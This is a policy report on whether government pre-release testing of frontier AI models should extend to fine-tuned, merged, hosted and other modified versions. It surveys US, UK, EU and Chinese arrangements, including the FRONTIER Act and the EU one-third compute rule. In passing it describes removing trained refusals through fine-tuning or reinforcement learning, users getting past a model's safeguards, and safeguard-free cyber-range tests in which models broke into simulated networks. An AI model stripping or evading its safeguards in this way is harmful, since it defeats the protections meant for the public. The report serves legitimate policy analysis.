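# Government testing before release: should it cover modified, fine-tuned and third-party hosted versions of frontier AI models?

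## Modified models, hosted copies and government testing: the basics

In pre-release testing, a government body, or someone working for it, examines a new AI model before the developer offers it to customers or the public. This testing applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose systems among the most capable of their time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, does the testing in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in Britain.

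Suppose CAISI examines a new model and finds nothing that would lead the developer to hold it back, so the developer releases it. A security company then trains the model further on its own records of past break-ins, and a cloud company runs the result for the security company's clients. Those clients now depend on a model that no government body has examined, although it is based on one that CAISI tested. Whether the testing should have covered the second model too depends largely on how much the extra training changed it, but also on which of the companies could have given the changed model to a tester. The company that trained the first model is the original developer, the one that changed it is the modifier, and the one that runs it for users is the host. One company may fill all three roles.

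### How a model changes

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A frontier model has many billions of them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the model text, measuring how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The number of arithmetic operations this takes, called training compute and measured in FLOP, is the most common legal measure of a model's scale. A model is closed-weight if its developer keeps the weights private and sells access through a service, and open-weight if the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

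Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data and with far less compute. A popular, inexpensive method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. The fine-tuned model uses W + BA in place of a table of weights W, where B and A are much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 addition, in which B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, needs 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. A host can therefore keep one copy of the original model and load a different addition for each customer.

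In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or program grades the attempt, and training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. Developers use it to build skills such as programming and to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone modifying a model can use it to undo those refusals. Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. This does not require copying any weights, so a distilled model can formally count as new however much of the other model's ability it has acquired.

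Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design. The simplest method takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights, αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂, and needs hardly any computing power. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that the model runs on cheaper machines. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed model loses some accuracy, and how much depends on the method.

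In the rest of this report, a "modified version" is a model produced by any of these techniques. A model's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights. Whoever runs the model can give it different standing instructions, connect it to a web browser or a command line, or remove the filter that screened its answers.

### Ability, tendency and safeguard

Calling a model "safe" conflates its capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, which testers have to distinguish. Capabilities are what the model can do when a skilled person tries hard to get it to perform a task. Tendencies are what it tends to do in use, including things nobody asked for. Safeguards are the measures meant to prevent misuse: trained refusals, input and output filters, account monitoring, and limits on who may use the model.

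Trained refusals are both a tendency of the model and a safeguard added by the developer. Because they are part of the weights, fine-tuning can change them. Filters and monitoring are outside the weights, and whoever runs the service controls them.

DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI built with CAISI, illustrates the difference between a model's ability and its tendencies. The questions have both legitimate and dangerous uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, about 30 frontier models were right roughly half the time and the best about two thirds of the time, which is a measure of ability. Even when a model flagged a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered it, which is a tendency. This surprised Scale's research lead, who had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and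 the benefit fell. The figures are Scale's own.

A modification may affect only one of these. Removing refusals exposes whatever chemistry knowledge a model already has, without adding any. Fine-tuning on specialist data may make the model more capable in that field. A host that removes a filter considerably changes what users can obtain without changing the model itself. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour in ways the modifier didn't intend, so the modifier's stated purpose is an uncertain guide to the effects.

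### The kinds of version

The table sets out the usual arrangements. Contracts vary, particularly where a cloud company runs a closed-weight model under licence.

| Version | Who holds the weights | Who controls the safeguards | Who could give a tester access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own update | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer |
| The developer's special edition, such as a cyber or government edition | Original developer; sometimes also a secure facility of the customer's | Original developer, often with looser refusals for vetted users | Original developer, with the customer's consent if the copy runs in its facility |
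| A customer's fine-tune of a closed-weight model, made through the developer's service | Original developer; the customer normally never receives them | Divided: the developer keeps filters and monitoring, while the customer's training data can alter trained refusals | Original developer, subject to its contract with the customer; the customer, through its own account |
| A fine-tune of an open-weight model | The modifier, its host, and anyone who downloads it if the modifier publishes it | Whoever runs it | The modifier or host; nobody's permission is needed if the weights are public |
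| An unchanged copy on another company's cloud | The host, under licence or by download | The host, within the licence terms | The host; the developer can supply the same weights but not the host's set-up |
| An application or agent built around a model | Original developer or host; the application's maker often holds none | Divided: refusals come with the model, while instructions, tools and permissions come from the application's maker | The application's maker for the whole product; the developer for the model alone |

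A government that has an agreement with the original developer can ask that developer about testing updates, special editions and fine-tunes made through the developer's own service. Customer fine-tunes raise a confidentiality question, since the training data may include medical files or source code, but the weights are on the developer's machines.

Open-weight models are easier to examine than closed ones, but harder to keep track of. CAISI did not need an invitation to assess GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. The assessment appears on the website of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on the page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the name CAISI took later that year. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and another open model,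 DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks and found that they performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Both bodies could run these tests because the original models were public. If a company fine-tunes such a model and keeps the result on its own servers, testers cannot download it, and the original developer may not know it exists.

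When a third party hosts a model, a tester who receives identical weights from the developer can learn about the model itself but not about the filters, standing instructions and monitoring that the host has added.

### What a government test consists of

A government test gives the developer a set of findings, and the developer decides what to do about them. The common description of a model "passing" such a test therefore overstates what happens. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* describes the agreements' purposes as information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding in government of what the models can do. The announcement mentions no pass mark and no power to stop a release.

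The May agreements extended an older arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. These memoranda were not legally binding, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that they covered access both before and after release. By May 2026 the two companies had renegotiated their terms, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models before public release* (Tom's Hardware), every major American frontier laboratory now takes part.

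According to NIST, developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can measure what a model can do without first having to get past its refusals. Specialists from other parts of government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but the agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

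The tests take several forms. Question sets like DualChem are the simplest, and their makers keep the questions back, because a model that has met them in training will score well for the wrong reason. Others measure uplift, meaning how much help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knew. CAISI has yet to settle how best to do this: in November 2026 it opened a draft guide for public comment, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

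Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into, have produced the most striking published results. In April 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. AISI has since built harder ones with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. AISI had planned to keep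 using Zero Energy for several months.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and the security centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautioned that they do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. TRT Haber also reported OpenAI's response, which was that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the version put on sale two weeks before the results appeared had stricter safeguards. The model in use can therefore differ from the one tested even before any customer modifies it.

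This gap is deliberate, and it makes the test results more useful for some questions about the security company in the opening example than for others. Evaluators who have measured a model with its refusals removed already know roughly what someone could obtain by fine-tuning the refusals away. They know much less about a version that fine-tuning has made more skilled. A test without safeguards also doesn't show how well a given host's safeguards work.

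NIST describes the companies in these agreements as frontier AI developers. Google and Microsoft also sell cloud access to other companies' models, but the May announcement does not extend the agreements to those hosted models or to versions that customers fine-tune. The agreements provide for assessment after release, which could in principle cover both.

### Who has access, and on what terms

CAISI tests models with their developers' consent. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that the president could compel developers to submit their models under existing law. The likeliest statute, the Defense Production Act, lets the government gather information from industry, but they read that power as meant for inspecting books and surveying supply chains, and poorly suited to forcing a company to hand over a model. They prefer a voluntary testing window of two or three weeks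 before release, and expect laboratories to accept it because none would want to have skipped the test if an attack followed. Executive Order 14409 deals separately with models whose cyber capabilities meet a classified threshold. The White House also finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. Outsiders have had to rely on press accounts of its scope. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that it applies only to closed models.

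The center is small and unsettled. In November the Associated Press reported that the center's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office (PBS News ran the story as *AP sources*, 2026). The longer version in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on particular systems, which members of Congress began to ask about in August. Some critics fear political interference with the findings, while others expect closeness to the president to bring money and attention. The lack of published reports is the more immediate problem for anyone judging whether a test result carries over to a modified version, because they need to know what the testers examined.

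UK AISI is better funded than CAISI but has no more legal power. Britain promised it a further £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model.

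That weakness showed in September, when the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which the company said was available only to certain American organisations. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. The report came two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

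An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to de Zoete's letter, which Mint reported on in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models before UK access*. Both statements would be consistent with a rule about which government gets access first, but not with a standing ban on sharing.

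On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described this as a reversal of US policy. Narayan did not list all the models, and The Indian Express noted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that ministers had never confirmed any general loss of access. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In December AISI published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that it has kept access to OpenAI's models, at least.

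In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee recommends a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit deployment. AISI would continue to supply the technical evidence.

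## What American orders, laws and bills say about modified versions

American orders, laws and bills on frontier models use similar names for different requirements. Some provide for government testing of the model itself. Others require the developer to publish its own assessments or to pay an outside organisation to check its safety procedures. A publication rule can require a new report every time a model changes without the government ever running the changed model.

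At the end of 2026, no federal or state law requires developers to give government testers a frontier model, whether original or modified. Federal testing relies on voluntary agreements and an executive order, while the state laws deal with publication. Congress is considering bills on both testing and publication, which differ a good deal in how they treat modified models.

### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

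President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

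The departments also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence, preclearance or permit.

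The order does not mention fine-tuned, merged or otherwise modified versions, but its definition could cover some of them. The threshold depends on what a model can do, whereas most other American texts use training compute. A model that a security company had fine-tuned into a skilled attacker could therefore qualify, however little compute the fine-tuning took. The company could presumably use the framework too, since the order does not define "developer". A modification that made a model much better at chemistry would not make it qualify, because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. This focus is consistent with the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which says the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector.

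The benchmark is classified, so a company that has fine-tuned a model cannot run it to check whether the new version meets the threshold. The company can find out only by asking the government, which it is not required to do. The order also does not specify whether a modified version of a covered model is automatically covered or needs its own assessment.

The 30-day window also leaves a gap because it closes when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. If the partners find faults that lead the developer to retrain the model or tighten its filters, the order provides no second period of access to the changed version.

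The order also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations may well receive a model inside a supplier's product, with the supplier's instructions, tools and perhaps fine-tuning added. The order thus encourages the spread of adapted versions but does not provide for testing them.

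The August framework may deal with some of this, but it had not been published by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the White House had not released it by 13 October, and that it was unclear which models it covers and who may read it. If press reports that it applies only to closed models are right, it does not cover fine-tunes of open-weight models. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the order disclaims any power to license.

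### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

A letter the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June gives that description some support. It was an "is-informed" letter, a notice under export-control rules that a company needs a licence for a particular export even where the general rules would not require one. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and followed researchers' discovery that users could get past the models' safeguards.

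Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, but the government lifted its restrictions on them at different times. A threshold based only on the underlying model's capability could not explain this difference. Officials appear to have taken each version's safeguards into account. If they applied the same reasoning to other companies' products, a version modified to remove its safeguards would need its own decision.

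However, an export licence is a poor substitute for a test, because it controls who may receive a model and can be granted or refused without measuring what the model does. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 had also covered the weights of advanced closed models, but the department dropped it before companies had to comply. Mills's description of the letter as the first direct application of American export controls to model weights is therefore correct only for controls that took effect.

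OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages. Between stages, a developer can change the filters, the account limits and even the weights. The government could therefore test at several points in a staged release, but the executive order provides for access only before the first stage.

### Bills that would require government testing

The American AI Security Act would make voluntary access mandatory and extend it to modified models. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the bill on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its initial release, and again before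 deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the review would be wider than the one in the executive order. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

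The proposal's reach depends on what counts as a "substantial" modification. New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation* described the September proposal as requiring reviews before "new versions" of the most powerful models come out. Read literally, that would cover even a developer's routine updates. MeriTalk's account limits reviews to substantial modifications, which would exclude minor changes, but someone would have to decide which changes are minor, and that decision would largely determine the NSA's workload.

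The definition of "developer" matters just as much. If it covers only the company that trained the original model, the fine-tuned version made by the security company in the opening example needs no review, even if it has become far better at hacking. If it also covers anyone who substantially modifies a covered model, the security company must give the NSA access and may have to wait 60 days before its clients can use the product.

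The rule on missed deadlines would matter more for modified versions than for originals, because there could be so many more of them. The rule prevents a backlog at the NSA from becoming an indefinite ban. But if the agency received more submissions than it could review in time, models could go through unexamined, including the few that most needed attention, unless it could decide which to take first. A bill that required a finished review in every case would avoid that weakness, but every modifier would have to wait for the agency to catch up.

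Gottheimer wants the government to do the testing because, he said on 17 November, outside testing organisations lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, though they can help developers assess their models. On cyber and weapons questions, his point about clearances seems stronger than his point about capacity, because the tests may draw on classified knowledge. Capacity is also a problem for government testers, and adding modified versions makes it worse.

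Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed compulsory evaluation in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require the Energy Department to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. The bill would prohibit any person from deploying an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with the developers' obligations. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

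The bill's obligations fall on each covered developer, but its prohibition uses the word "person" and so is not confined to the company that originally trained a system. A modifier that deployed its own version could therefore face the prohibition if that version counted as an advanced AI system. It might struggle to comply, because the material the bill lists includes detailed information about a system's training and architecture, and a company that has fine-tuned someone else's model often knows little about either. A testing law that applies to modifiers has to let them rely on information from the original developer, or require the original developer to supply it.

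### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has much more detailed wording on modification but does not provide for routine government testing. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed it on 23 July with Scott Franklin of Florida. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is one of its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June and then split into eleven bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

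The bill applies to a "frontier developer", an entity that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its duties grow with the size of the company:

- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a frontier model that is new or includes a substantial modification. The report covers the model's intended use, its restrictions and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk.
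- A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year. To count as large, a company needs more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Spending on fine-tuning and modification counts towards the second figure.
- A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must in addition retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses.

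The verification organisation judges whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and risk mitigation are adequate. It may use benchmarks, but the bill does not require it to test each model, let alone each version, before release. The organisation reports at least every six months, so a developer could release several updates between reports.

#### Whose computing counts

A model's compute total under the bill includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The rule is easy to apply when one company does all the work. If it trains a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then uses 0.2 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model counts as a frontier model. The company cannot avoid the law by splitting training into stages that each stay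 below the threshold.

If a different company carries out the reinforcement learning, whether the bill applies depends on what "the developer" means. If the total includes all the computing used to train the model, regardless of who did it, the second company has trained a frontier model, even though it did less than a fifth of the computing. If each company counts only its own computing, neither has reached 10²⁶, and the bill does not cover the model, although it would have if one company had done all the training.

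A much more common case is a customer's small fine-tune of a model already above the threshold. Suppose a hospital group uses 10²¹ FLOP to fine-tune a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or about one part in 300,000. The resulting model took well over 10²⁶ FLOP to train in total, and the hospital group has trained it in the ordinary sense of the word. On that reading, the group is a frontier developer. It would have to publish a transparency report when it deployed the model to third parties, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It would not need the framework or the audit, since it is unlikely to have spent $1 billion on AI.

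The definition of a frontier developer supports the opposite reading. It covers an entity that trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and the hospital did not use that much. This seems the better reading, and it fits the sponsors' stated aim of concentrating on the largest developers. But the bill is not explicit, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. A sentence stating whether the original model's compute counts toward a modifier's total would remove the doubt.

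#### A change in the model or a change in its use

The bill uses "substantial modification" in two senses. In the compute rule, the phrase follows mentions of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it naturally means further work on the model. But the bill separately defines it as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. The definition's examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing the weights and adding a new feature.

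The second sense fits the case where a developer opens its model to outside modification. A developer that launches a fine-tuning service would have to report its assessment of the model under the new arrangement, and a sensible assessment would consider what customers might do with the service. It is not clear that the developer would have to report again each time a customer used it. The developer would assess a class of modified versions in advance, which takes far less work than assessing them one by one but depends on foreseeing what they will be like.

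The definition fits changes to the model itself less well. Suppose a developer puts retrained weights behind an existing product, with the same price, features and customers. The model may have become much more capable even though its deployment has hardly changed. The developer would still owe a report if the retrained model counted as "new", but the bill doesn't define that word. This also makes it unclear whether the developer would owe a report for customers' fine-tunes. Deployment means making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so a developer that runs a customer's fine-tuned model for that customer could arguably be deploying a new model.

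| Change to a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Would the FRONTIER Act require a new transparency report? |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights | Yes, if the change calls for a catastrophic-risk assessment; the bill uses this as an example |
| The developer opens a fine-tuning service | Yes, on the same condition; this is also one of the bill's examples |
| The developer substitutes retrained weights in an existing product | Yes if the result is a "new" model; otherwise doubtful |
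| A customer fine-tunes the model through the developer's service | Unclear; the definition fits the opening of the service better than its use |
| Another company fine-tunes published weights and offers the result | Unclear; it depends on whether that company inherits the original compute |
| Another company only compresses published weights | Probably not, since it has trained little or nothing |

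The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days from enactment to issue criteria for which modifications count as substantial. Large developers would also have to explain in their frameworks how they decide this. Until the criteria were issued, the decision would depend heavily on the judgement of developers, who have an interest in finding their changes minor.

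A developer that supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security or national security reasons can postpone publishing the report until it deploys the model on ordinary terms, but it must send the report to the Under Secretary no later than the confidential deployment. Officials would therefore learn of a restricted cyber or government edition before the public did, though they would receive the developer's account of the model rather than the model itself.

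#### Checks after release and emergency orders

The bill covers modified versions more fully in the parts that apply after release. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, including after a substantial modification to its "model, system, or operations". A verification organisation would have seven days to file a supplementary report once it concluded that material changes to a model had made its earlier finding invalid. Only a handful of companies would be large enough to need an assessment. Unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have to report.

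The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a frontier developer's use or deployment of a model if there is an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order 90 days.

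Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order covers any model made by changing the named model's weights, including by "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, quantization, pruning, or merging with another model". (Pruning removes weights that contribute little.) It also covers models trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs, which includes distillation, but only if they are developed after the order. The transparency rules contain no such list, which suggests that the drafters did not intend every fine-tune to need its own report, though they could have said so explicitly.

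An order's effect on independent modifiers is less certain than the list suggests. The order binds the frontier developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. A company that downloaded the weights earlier and works independently may not belong to any of these groups, even though the order covers its model. Many copies and fine-tunes of open-weight models could therefore remain in use.

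The bill's nearest equivalent to a government test is in its emergency provisions. If the Secretary has published methods relevant to the risk, officials must use them in a technical assessment before the Secretary makes the finding required for a final order. The assessment takes place once officials suspect serious danger, and can come after a provisional order, so no one could use it to determine in advance whether a modified version was safe to release.

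An order could also depend on whether particular safeguards are present, so the Secretary could restrict one version of a model and permit another with stronger filters, much as the government eventually distinguished between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future export-control letter based substantially on such a risk would be unenforceable unless Commerce followed the procedure, but a letter with another justification might still be enforceable.

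### California, New York and Illinois

State law already contains the idea of a substantial modification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the main obligations in the June discussion draft, the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, largely mirrored those in recent state laws on frontier AI. Those obligations included a transparency report before or at the deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model.

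| Law | What it covers | Change that brings new duties | Who must act | Does the government test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the developer's later fine-tuning | Deployment of a substantially modified version | The frontier developer, with further duties for large ones | No; the law requires publication and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier models, on lines close to California's | Deployment of a substantially modified version | The frontier developer, with further duties for large ones | No; the duties are publication and reporting |
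| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier models, on the same general pattern | A substantial modification | The frontier developer | No; the duties fall on the developer |

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. California's compute rule counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", nearly the same words as in the federal bill. The hospital's uncertainty about whether it has become a frontier developer is therefore a problem under existing law as well as in the federal bill. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Developers choose this method themselves, though the state can hold them to what they publish.

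The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or evaluation, and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of all three states. The restriction covers requirements that a developer give outsiders access to a model or its weights for evaluation, so a state could not require testing of modified versions on its own. States could still regulate how companies use and deploy AI, as long as they placed no duties on developers concerning how a model is developed, trained, evaluated or released.

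The bill's definition of a developer for this purpose is much wider than the one that triggers its federal duties. It covers any entity that trains or owns an AI model, with no compute threshold, except companies that only deploy one. A company that fine-tunes a model may therefore fall below the threshold for federal duties but still be protected from state duties on catastrophic risk. The hospital is in that position if it counts only its own 10²¹ FLOP, and so is the security company, whose product is more plausibly dangerous.

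Trahan began reworking the bill in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report describing a version that would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. A state could then regulate modified models more strictly than Congress does. This version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop further AI largely without people. The reported changes do not affect the compute rule or the definition of a substantial modification.

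Obernolte had not agreed to the new version, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The American AI Security Act, the Risk Evaluation Act and the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and sponsors who reintroduce the bills can rewrite their definitions.

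## When European and Chinese rules treat a modified model as a new one

The American bills leave officials or developers to decide which modifications are substantial. The European Commission has published a numerical threshold, under which a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on legal duties for the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. China's rules depend on where a service gets its model. A service with its own model goes through a national filing, while an application that only calls a model already on file needs a lighter registration.

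The European and Chinese systems both differ from CAISI's. European providers test their own models, and officials can check the work. Chinese rules require the company offering a service to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator.

### Who does the testing in Europe

The EU's AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Under these heavier duties, listed in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also notify the Commission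 within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. It does not have to hand the model over or wait for approval.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to check this work through its AI Office. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out its powers to demand information, evaluate models, require providers to fix or recall them, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers exist to enforce providers' duties, so the definition of a provider largely determines which modified versions they cover.

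Compelled evaluations may be rare. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical dialogue with companies. The office expects more intensive dialogue after August 2026 and would use its formal powers if voluntary discussions fell short.

### The one-third rule

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the company doing the fine-tuning becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, it becomes one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

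The threshold is relative to the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more computing on a larger model. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training all the weights on D′ tokens of new data takes about 6 × P × D′. Since 6 × P appears in both formulas, the modifier exceeds the threshold when D′ is more than a third of D. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than 5 trillion tokens of further training, far more than an ordinary fine-tune uses. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

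The criterion is not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Because the criterion is only "indicative", a company could also become a provider through a modification that uses little compute but transforms what a model can do. The Commission's FAQ is less cautious. It says companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass one third. A company below that threshold could reasonably rely on the FAQ, although a court might later disagree.

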